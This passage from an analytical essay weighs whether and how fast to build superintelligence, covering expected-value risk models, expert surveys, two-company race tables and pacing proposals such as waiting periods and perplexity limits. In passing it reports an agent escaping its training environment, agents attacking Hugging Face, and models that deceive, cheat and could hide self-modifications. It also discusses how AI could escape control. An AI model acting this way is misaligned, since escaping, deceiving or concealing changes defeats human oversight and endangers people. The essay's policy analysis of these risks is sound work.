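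The model also doesn't account for how the deaths are distributed. In a footnote, Bostrom allows *p* to stand for the expected share of people who die. Suppose a drug would certainly kill 97 people in every 100 and let the other three live for 1,400 years. That adds up to 4,200 years of life, compared with 4,000 if all 100 live for another 40, so under the model, giving people the drug is the better choice. Jones acknowledges a related problem with his own model, which treats the death of 10% of the population as equivalent to a 10% chance of extinction, though many people think the chance of extinction is worse.

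Caring about the future doesn't always lower the acceptable risk in Jones's model. Suppose the same number of people are born each year forever, and successful AI would double how long each of them lives. Someone who counts all those lives equally should accept a risk of up to 50% if the only alternative is never to build it. But if people can build it more safely later, nearly all those generations would still get the longer lives, so the argument gives little reason to hurry.

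### How likely is failure?

The best-known survey asked AI researchers in 2023 about the chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a median answer of 5% and a mean of 16.2% among 1,321 researchers. AI Impacts' *FAQ*, from the team that ran the survey, reports that four wordings of the question produced similar medians, 5% for three and 10% for the fourth. That makes it less likely that the answers depended on the wording, but the estimates could still be wrong.

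In May and June 2026, a panel of experts estimated the chance of an AI-caused catastrophe killing more than a tenth of the world's population by 2100. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports a median of 2% if AI progressed slowly up to 2030 and 10% if it progressed rapidly. Individual estimates cover almost the whole range. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists LeCun at below 0.01%, Christiano at 46% and Yudkowsky at above 95%. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) lists Yampolskiy at 99.99%, Amodei at 10–25% and Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, at 10–20%.

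Hinton told CNN that anyone who gives such a number is "really just making a wild guess". Shendruk (2026) similarly objects in *Stop trusting the extinction math* that a percentage gives scientific authority to a claim with no data behind it. Asking more people doesn't necessarily help, because they may all be relying on the same arguments. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) put the researchers' question to 241 language models, whose answers probably reflected what people had already written about the subject.

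These estimates also differ from the probability used in the model, which is the chance of failure if people build a superintelligence at a particular time and in a particular way. If all the danger comes from superintelligence, someone who puts the overall risk at 10% and the chance that anyone builds one at 50% must put the risk of building one at 20%. Some estimates also include terrorists using AI to make weapons, which is a different failure from losing control of the AI.

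Using the mean rather than the median risk estimate can also change the answer. If success would make the world 10% better, building is better than never building only if the risk is below 9%. Building would be the better choice at the median researcher's estimate of 5%, but not at the mean of 16.2%. Someone who trusted every researcher equally should use the mean, because the model's result depends on the average chance of failure. But the few researchers with very high estimates have a large effect on the mean.

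With so much disagreement, calculating how much the risk would have to change before the decision changed is more useful than calculating a single expected value. In the earlier example, a two-year delay loses 2% of the value each year. If the risk starts at 50%, the delay is worthwhile if it lowers the risk to just under 48%. If the risk starts at 5%, the delay has to lower it to about 1%. Someone who thinks the risk is high therefore has a good case for waiting even if research is slow, while someone who thinks it is low needs research to remove most of it. They can both work this out without agreeing on *B*.

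### Tiny chances and huge stakes

The exact probability can seem irrelevant when the stakes are enormous. *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI* describes an argument of this kind that goes back to Bostrom's earlier work. If humanity spread through space, more than 10^23 people might eventually live. Reducing the chance of extinction by one in a trillion would then be worth 10^11 lives, over ten times as many as there are people today. On this reasoning, almost any delay that made AI slightly safer would be worth it, even if billions of people died in the meantime.

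A builder could use the same arithmetic to argue for speed. If there were a one-in-a-trillion chance that humanity will face a plague that only a superintelligence built soon could stop, hurrying would also be worth 10^11 lives. Nobody has evidence about which of these tiny chances is larger, so multiplying them by 10^23 lives only makes an arbitrary guess look decisive.

The essay's first objection is that Bostrom's argument was about risks that would end all intelligent life on Earth. An AI that killed all humans might go on to build its own civilisation. That civilisation could preserve some of the lost value if its members had lives worth living, but whether they would is also unknown.

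A huge prize can also mislead builders. Jones shows that if γ is 1 or less, unlimited wealth justifies any risk short of certain extinction. He finds this result unappealing, and it is a good reason to doubt that γ is so low. Long lifespans can have the same effect in Bostrom's first model. If success would let people live for a million years, the limit rises from 97% to 99.996%, and hardly any evidence of danger could change the result. When a model's result stays the same whatever people learn about safety, it depends almost entirely on the assumed size of the prize.

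A risk of 5% or 10% is not tiny, so none of this is a reason to ignore it. People buy insurance against much less likely disasters. If the survey estimates are even roughly right, the possible deaths of the eight billion people alive now are enough to justify serious precautions, even without counting 10^23 future lives.

### Russian roulette and loaded dice

Yampolskiy and the lawyer and philosopher Tam Hunt have compared building a superintelligence to playing Russian roulette with "a live round in almost every chamber". With only one bullet in six chambers, the risk of death would be 16.7%. Under the simple model, it would be rational to pull the trigger for a prize that made life 25% better, but few people would do it. Those who refuse may think that no prize of that size is worth risking their lives for, in which case their true *B* is lower than 1.25. Or they may have reasons that an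 expected value leaves out.

Bostrom rejects the comparison to Russian roulette because a person who declines to play is safe, while about 170,000 people die every day without a superintelligence. This argument is fair for individuals but weaker for humanity as a whole, which isn't dying of old age and could delay building a superintelligence for decades. Even individuals might accept a short delay that made it much safer, just as a patient who needs surgery would usually wait a month for a much better surgeon.

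A different objection, from Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), is that building AI is not like rolling "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed chance of disaster, because the risk depends on how people build and govern AI. Developers can train a model more carefully, examine what happens inside it and hold it back if something looks wrong. Amodei expects that the right choices could make the risks very small.

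The model supports part of this reply. If *B* is 1.25, careless development with a 30% chance of failure would be worth 0.875, while careful development with a 10% chance would be worth 1.125. Whether to build therefore depends on how carefully people would do it. A single figure for the risk from AI leaves out this difference, and can make disaster look like a natural event when it would partly result from people's decisions.

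But even if people can change the odds, they may not be able to make them good enough. If Yampolskiy is right that nobody can control a superintelligence, care might reduce the risk from 99.99% to 99%, which would still be far too high. The risk that matters is also that of the system people will actually build, possibly in a hurry and in competition with others, rather than the best one they could build. Fortune (2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Amodei's company, Anthropic, put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade at more than 10%. Hubinger added that the company had no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence and wasn't clearly on track to get one.

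Amodei says that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that safe AI was impossible. For that promise to limit the risk, the company would need to decide in advance what evidence would change its mind. By the simple model, building would be justified even at a 25% risk, Amodei's upper estimate, if success made the world more than a third better. Building now would not be justified if a short delay could greatly reduce the risk.

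### Betting with other people's lives

The few people who decide whether to build a superintelligence would be risking everyone's lives, and they may have more to gain than everyone else. Suppose not building it is worth 1 to each person and failure is worth 0, while success is worth 3 to a company's owners, who would become extremely powerful, and 1.25 to other people. At a 30% risk of failure, the bet is worth 2.1 to the owners and 0.875 to everyone else. The owners could therefore rationally take a bet that makes most people worse off on average. Binder similarly worries that selfish actors would accept larger risks than humanity should, so better safety methods might encourage them to build sooner without reducing the overall risk.

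Surgeons normally need a patient's consent, and Häggström is shocked that Bostrom doesn't discuss consent. Requiring everyone on Earth to agree would amount to a ban, and Häggström thinks that is probably too much to ask. He would require at least the informed consent of a solid majority of the world's population. Similarly, tens of thousands of people signed a statement in late 2025 calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is "strong public buy-in" and broad scientific consensus that it will be safe and controllable, according to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025).

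In reply to a reader who raised the same issue, Bostrom said that the patient does make the final decision, and that an analysis of the options can inform the choice whoever makes it. This is a reasonable defence of doing the calculation, but humanity isn't a single patient, and Bostrom's own model implies that people should want to launch at different times. If research removes 10% of the risk each year, someone with five years to live should want to launch when the risk falls to about 65%, while someone with 60 years left should want to wait until it is about 13%. Bostrom accepts that old, sick and poor people generally have reason to prefer an earlier launch, and suggests that giving extra weight to the worst off would favour speed.

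A majority vote wouldn't remove this conflict. If a majority voted to build, the people who voted against it would still face the danger, and so would young children, who had no vote. If a majority voted to wait, some dying people who hadn't agreed to wait would miss a treatment that might have saved them. But the voters could reverse a decision to wait, at least for everyone who was still alive, while a failed launch would leave nobody to reconsider it. That is a good reason to require wider agreement for building than for waiting, unless a temporary pause is likely to become permanent, as Bostrom fears it might.

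## Why do some researchers pursue control anyway?

Some people who consider superintelligence dangerous are trying to build it anyway. They argue that the benefits are too great to give up, that someone else will build it if they don't, and that careful builders can make it safer. Others would rather delay or ban it, but still work on ways to control it in case the delay ends too soon.

### Clune's reasons for building

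Jeff Clune helped to develop the Darwin Gödel Machine, the coding agent that edits its own code, and recently co-founded Recursive Superintelligence, a company that works on self-improving AI. Clune, in *Why I work on self-improving AI despite the risks*, describes losing sleep over the decision and gives three reasons for it:

- The benefits will probably outweigh the risks. Superintelligence could cure all diseases, create abundance and give everyone an almost free education.
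- Humanity will inevitably make self-improving AI, so people who care about safety should help to make it go well.
- Self-improving methods can themselves make AI safer.

Weighing benefits against risks leaves out the option of waiting. Clune mentions children dying of leukaemia and parents with Alzheimer's disease. Any delay is a loss for those families, but Clune doesn't estimate how much safer a delay would make a superintelligence. Some of the benefits might not need a superintelligence, since an AI doesn't have to redesign itself to design drugs or teach algebra.

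Earlier research by Clune and others at Recursive partly supports the claim about safety. Rainbow Teaming generates many different prompts that might make a model misbehave, and Automated Capability Discovery uses a model to look for surprising abilities and failures. Developers can then try to fix the problems these methods find. However, the methods also work on a model that never changes itself, so they aren't a reason to build one that does.

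They can also make a model look safer than it is. Suppose a model has 1,000 faults and the search can find 900 of them. After the developers fix those, the search finds nothing, although 100 faults remain.

The remaining argument is that self-improving AI is inevitable, a claim many other builders also make. In a passage quoted by Lawfare, Anthropic calls its position "a calculated bet". The company thinks that if powerful AI is coming regardless, it is better to have safety-focused developers at the frontier than to leave it to others.

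### Amodei's race to the top

Amodei considers stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He argues that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that AI's benefits are great, and that people can build it safely.

The argument about authoritarian states depends on the one about safety. If Aguirre is right that the winner of the race would soon lose control, other countries would still have a strong reason to prevent an authoritarian state from building a superintelligence, but no reason to build one first.

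Amodei hopes to start what he calls a "race to the top", in which Anthropic shows that careful practices are compatible with commercial success and other companies copy them. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices attracted them. He says that once a few have done this, those companies almost always become more interested in those practices. This seems plausible for practices that are easy to adopt, but a rival may be less willing to copy one that would delay it by several months.

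He also admits that, although a leading company has more influence over the others, it speeds up the whole field by staying ahead.

A hypothetical example shows when a careful company could reduce the risk by joining the race to build superintelligence. Suppose its system would have a 20% chance of escaping control, and a careless company's a 40% chance. If the careful company stays out, the risk is 40%. If it joins and each company is equally likely to finish first, the average risk falls to 30%. But if competition makes both hurry and adds ten percentage points to each company's risk, the average is 40% again, so joining doesn't reduce the risk. If the careful company's example then persuades its rival to take precautions that lower the rival's risk by ten points, the average is 35%. Nobody has measured any of these effects, so good intentions alone aren't enough to show that a careful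 company makes the world safer.

Amodei no longer thinks it is enough to be careful while developing AI at full speed. In September he wrote that a pause would have made little sense in 2023, because studying that year's models to learn about alignment was like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models can deceive, cheat and carry out cyberattacks, so researchers can learn much more from them. Amodei believes that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. The attack on Hugging Face also alarmed him, and he worries that within 6 to 12 months a similar group of agents could take over much of the internet's computers and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

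### Working on control while hoping for delay

Researchers can work on controlling a superintelligence without wanting one to be built. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) call it extremely urgent to slow the growth of AI's capabilities. They still analyse a limit they consider weaker than other proposals, because it would be better than nothing and could form part of a stronger set of rules.

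The same reasoning applies to technical work. If there is a 60% chance that somebody builds a superintelligence and a 30% chance that it then escapes control, the total risk is 18%. Research that cuts the chance of escape to 20% reduces the total to 12%, even if the researchers would prefer that nobody build it.

The benefit disappears if the research makes people more willing to build a superintelligence. If the chance that somebody builds one rises from 60% to 90%, the total risk returns to 18%. Researchers who want delay therefore have reason to prefer work that makes dangerous systems easier to detect or contain over work that mainly makes them more useful to customers.

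### A race between two developers

The claim that someone else will build a superintelligence anyway is easiest to examine with two companies, A and B. Suppose success is worth 100 points in total. If one company is ahead, it gets 80 and its rival gets 20. If they are level, each gets 50. A catastrophe leaves both with nothing. The chance of catastrophe is 10% if both slow down, 30% if only one does and 40% if neither does.

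| | B slows down | B continues |
|---|---|---|
| **A slows down** | A: 45, B: 45 | A: 14, B: 56 |
| **A continues** | A: 56, B: 14 | A: 30, B: 30 |

If B slows down, A can expect 45 points by slowing down too (90% of 50) and 56 by continuing (70% of 80). If B continues, A can expect 14 by slowing down and 30 by continuing. So whatever B does, A does better by continuing, and the same is true of B. In this prisoner's dilemma, both continue and expect 30, although both would prefer to slow down together and expect 45.

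The race results from the rewards, which people can change, even though it can look inevitable to each company. The race also depends on how much each company wants to be ahead. If company A slows down alone, the chance of catastrophe falls from 40% to 30%, so a company that cared only about avoiding catastrophe would slow down whatever its rival did.

A company might want to be ahead for unselfish reasons, because it trusts itself to use a superintelligence better than its rival would, but the rival probably thinks the same about itself.

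Rivals that face the same choice many times can often cooperate, because if one cheats, the other can punish it in the next round. Cooperation gets harder as superintelligence approaches, because a company that expects its next model to decide the race doesn't expect a later round in which it could be punished.

Companies do sometimes slow down alone, at least for a while. OpenAI says it paused training and testing of its most capable models in September "at a real competitive cost", after an agent escaped from its training environment (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). Anthropic has delayed the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks. Its CEO, Amodei, considers this a long time in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls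 for AI guardrails in new essay*). Both cases make it harder to claim that competition leaves companies no choice, though neither shows that a company would stop for years.

### What an enforceable agreement would change

Now suppose A and B agree to slow down, and a company that breaks the agreement loses 20 points. If the other company slows down, continuing is then worth 36 points and slowing down is worth 45. If the other company continues, continuing is worth 10 and slowing down is worth 14. Slowing down is now better in either case, even for a company that cares only about its own rewards.

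With a weaker penalty of 13, A should slow down if it expects B to slow down (45 against 43), but continue if it expects B to continue (17 against 14). The companies could then end up both slowing down or both continuing, depending on what each expects the other to do.

The chance of getting caught matters as much as the penalty. If inspectors detect only half of all violations, the penalty has to be 40 points to have the same average effect as a 20-point penalty imposed for every violation. This is why proposals for slowing AI focus so much on inspection. Amodei considers giving outside evaluators employee-like access the key step in verifying any commitment to slow down. He also notes that some agreements between companies would be legally difficult without government support.

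In the paper on automated AI research, GovAI urges governments to require such access and to make companies report how much of their research AI does, how fast their models improve and how they use AI in important research decisions. It also calls on governments to develop verification tools for international agreements before they need them, so that countries can slow down without fear of falling behind. Olson (2026), in *"Window for action may close" if AI begins improving itself*, notes that the paper's authors include chief scientists and founders from competing companies. They consider a rapid intelligence explosion far from certain, but warn that people may have little time to act once it starts.

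An agreement between two companies would do little if a third continued. Amodei therefore also wants the United States to seek coordination with China, though he accepts that it would be hard to verify.

### When "someone else will do it" justifies nothing

Another gang's plan to rob the same bank does not excuse a bank robber. The argument that others would do it anyway has some force only if taking part makes the result less harmful than it would otherwise have been.

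That condition can fail because joining may make the race faster and more dangerous. In the two-company example, if B has slowed down and A continues, the chance of catastrophe rises from 10% to 30%. It can also fail because the careful builder may be no better at control than the careless one. If Yampolskiy is right that nobody can control a superintelligence, another company joining the race doesn't make it any safer.

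The prediction that rivals will continue development sometimes makes itself true, because each company continues only because it expects the others to. A company in that position can't fairly say it has no choice until it has offered to slow down under inspection and its rivals have refused.

"Inevitable" is also vague about time. Even if somebody will eventually build self-improving AI, that doesn't mean it will happen this decade, and a ten-year delay could make a large difference to safety. Clune promises to prioritise safety and to put more effort into it as the technology becomes more powerful, but doesn't name a result that would lead the company to stop. Without one, the inevitability argument could justify continuing no matter how badly the safety work went.

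### A wait between generations

Amodei has proposed a legal waiting period to slow recursive self-improvement. For perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, a company could not use a significantly more capable new model to improve the capabilities of future ones, and a government agency could extend the period substantially (quoted in Häggström, 2026, *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*).

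Anthropic is trying a 14-day version on its own. *Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’, a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* (Parekh, 2026) reports that the company can still use the new model for safety and security work during that time, and that Amodei calls the step an experiment rather than a permanent commitment.

A fixed wait slows development little while models take months to build, but would slow it a lot if AI became able to build its successors quickly. The table shows how many generations there would be per year if each model built the next one after a fixed wait.

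| Wait | If building takes 120 days | If building takes 1 day |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.0 | 365 |
| 14 days | 2.7 | 24 |
| 60 days | 2.0 | 6 |
| 90 days | 1.7 | 4 |

So even 14 days would prevent the most extreme kind of runaway, though 24 generations of superintelligence a year might still be far too many for people to check. METR's small team took 11 weeks to examine how fast Anthropic's models were improving. A review like that would fit into 90 days but not 14.

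Even during the wait, older models can continue to do research. The rule also doesn't limit how much each generation improves, and someone has to decide which models are capable enough for it to apply. Safety work and capability work also overlap. For example, a better way to stop a model from cheating on its training tasks may also produce a more capable model.

The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving* (2026) notes that Anthropic's own wait is much shorter than the one Amodei recommends for everyone, and links the difference to pressure from investors. The two-company table suggests the same explanation, since a company that waits alone bears the whole disadvantage, while a law would make its rivals wait too.

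Amodei's other proposals for the law would add checks during the wait. Government testers or licensed outside organisations could block a model's release or even its training inside the company. That would be closer to a gate than a delay is, because the company would have to get approval as well as wait.

### Limits on how capable a model may be

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, proposed in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* (November 2026) that AI companies agree on limits to how far superintelligence may exceed human ability. The limits could loosen as safety methods and human abilities improve, but a company would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each one.

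Altman and Brockman say they would rather never build superintelligence than give up humanity's control over its future. They also accept that people might not be able to control a system far beyond their understanding, even if it were perfectly aligned. Aguirre makes a similar argument in *Control Inversion*.

These researchers suggest starting by measuring capability with perplexity, which *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) recommends as a common yardstick. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text after pretraining, its first stage of training, and a lower perplexity means better prediction. If a model gives the correct next word a probability of 1/8 every time, its perplexity is 8, as if it were choosing among eight equally likely words. Researchers usually work with the logarithm of perplexity, called the pretraining loss.

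Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomed the idea on behalf of Anthropic and published the company's own figures, but described three drawbacks:

- **It misses later training.** After pretraining, companies use reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results on tasks such as coding. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than its o3 but scores only 137 on Anthropic's scale of overall capability, compared with 149 for o3. A limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3.
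- **Companies could cheat.** They could change the training so that the loss looks worse without making the model any weaker.
- **It could push companies towards more reinforcement learning.** Kaplan thinks this stage carries a greater risk of misalignment, and that faulty training tasks contributed to some recent incidents.

According to *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026), Anthropic also points out that companies could use the time gained to find better ways to train models.

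The history of OpenAI's models supports the criticism. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have similar perplexity, although OpenAI released them almost three years apart and the newer model is far more capable. Ivanov found in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* that, among models whose weights anyone can download, those with the same perplexity still improved about half as fast as the best ones overall. If this also holds for the leading companies' models, a cap on perplexity could at most halve the speed of progress.

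Halving the speed would still help people who need time for safety research a lot, but they would have to set the limit carefully. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) found in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that OpenAI's loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and has since fallen by about 0.156 a year. At the new rate, OpenAI would reach a limit 0.05 below its present level in about four months, rather than the more than two years it would have needed at the old rate.

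Kaplan would combine the loss with measures of a finished model's overall capability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much it speeds up AI research. The last two are more relevant to self-modification, because a model could predict text no better than its predecessor and still be much better at redesigning itself or hiding what it had changed.

Constantin notes that Altman and Brockman don't say where the first limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a company that ignored it. Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, calls the proposal a fancy way of saying there are no limits. That seems too harsh for a first proposal, and publishing the figures was a useful step. But without inspectors or penalties, the proposal doesn't change the rewards in the two-company table.

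### Slowing the car or stopping it

Häggström compares AI development to driving at 90 km/h in thick fog near the Grand Canyon. In September he thought Amodei was proposing to slow down to 50, when the only safe choice was to stop the car. After reading about the 14-day wait, he changed the figure to 85.

He estimates that people might lose the ability to stop AI after six more generations of self-improvement. The wait would then give humanity 6 × 14 = 84 extra days. Häggström calls the number of generations optimistic. But the calculation counts those days only as extra time to live. They would be worth more if researchers used them to find a fault that made the company stop.

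Häggström objects mainly on moral grounds. Amodei wants longer waits but won't adopt them without assurance that competitors will do the same. Häggström thinks that anyone on course to destroy the world should take every chance to delay it, whatever others do. He supports a strategy called "Stop Unilaterally and Raise Awareness". Mowshowitz and the programmer Vitalik Buterin have also defended it, while the writer Scott Alexander has argued against it.

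The two-company table supports Häggström, because A makes a catastrophe less likely by slowing down even if B does not. The earlier example of a careful and a careless company can support Amodei, because the risk rises if the careful one leaves. Häggström and Amodei disagree mainly about which example is closer to reality. Neither example includes the possibility that a company that stopped and publicly explained why might also change what governments and rivals do.

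In *Losing control of AI is actually the plan* (2026), the journalist Kelsey Piper argues that the public doesn't know what the AI companies intend. OpenAI says it is making strong progress towards an automated AI researcher by March 2028. If the plans succeed, Piper expects hundreds of thousands of AI agents to do the research while people read AI-written reports about it, which will arrive faster than they can finish them. She is convinced that people would try to stop this if they understood it.

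Piper is right that such reports are poor evidence if the agents that write them may be misaligned. But a company could automate research and still have people approve the results. It could let AI design a hundred possible successors and still spend three months testing one before using it. Kaplan writes that we must avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight. How much this oversight would protect us depends on whether it means a test like that or a person reading a summary.

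### Doubts about the promises

In the Future of Life Institute's *Leading figures condemn Anthropic for reckless race to recursive self-improvement* (2026), Max Tegmark, who chairs the institute, accuses Anthropic of warning the public about uncontrollable systems while telling investors that recursive self-improvement is its competitive advantage. Tegmark and Aguirre joined well-known authors, Nobel laureates and founders of other AI companies in signing a statement that calls the company's pursuit of technological dominance reckless.

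The accusation doesn't refute Amodei's reasons for building, because an inconsistent company can still have a good argument. But it does matter for his promise to stop if safe AI turned out to be impossible. The institute says that Anthropic weakened its safety policy in 2026 and abandoned an earlier promise to pause unsafe development. If a company can drop a promise when it becomes hard to keep, outsiders have good reason to want a law instead.

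Aguirre wants Anthropic to stop pursuing recursive self-improvement immediately and to campaign for a law requiring its competitors to stop too. This answers part of the inevitability argument, because Anthropic would also be trying to change what its competitors do.

The late-2025 call to ban superintelligence until there is scientific consensus and public support goes further than Altman and Brockman's proposal. They also say they won't build superintelligence if that means giving up human control, but their proposal lets development continue up to agreed limits. The ban would stop development until the builders had convinced people outside the company.

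The ban would rightly be permanent if control is impossible, because scientists should never reach that consensus. But if control is possible and hard to prove, the ban could last long after the risk had become small, and people would die of diseases that a superintelligence might have cured. A government would also have to define superintelligence before anyone built it. If automated research could produce one within weeks, a ban would have to cover some of the earlier steps, so its supporters might need waiting periods and capability limits too.

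Some of the strongest doubts come from inside the companies. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) cites more than two dozen sources who say AI's power is outpacing people's control over it. Many employees reportedly no longer believe their companies can safely release their most powerful models. They are debating whether to keep such models for internal use, offer narrower products to a few customers or stop training more powerful ones.

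The sources are anonymous, and people who are worried may be more likely to talk to a journalist. Their doubts are still some evidence, because they know models that outsiders haven't seen. Keeping those models inside the company would make it harder for criminals to misuse them, but it wouldn't prevent loss of control, since the company could still use them to build their successors.
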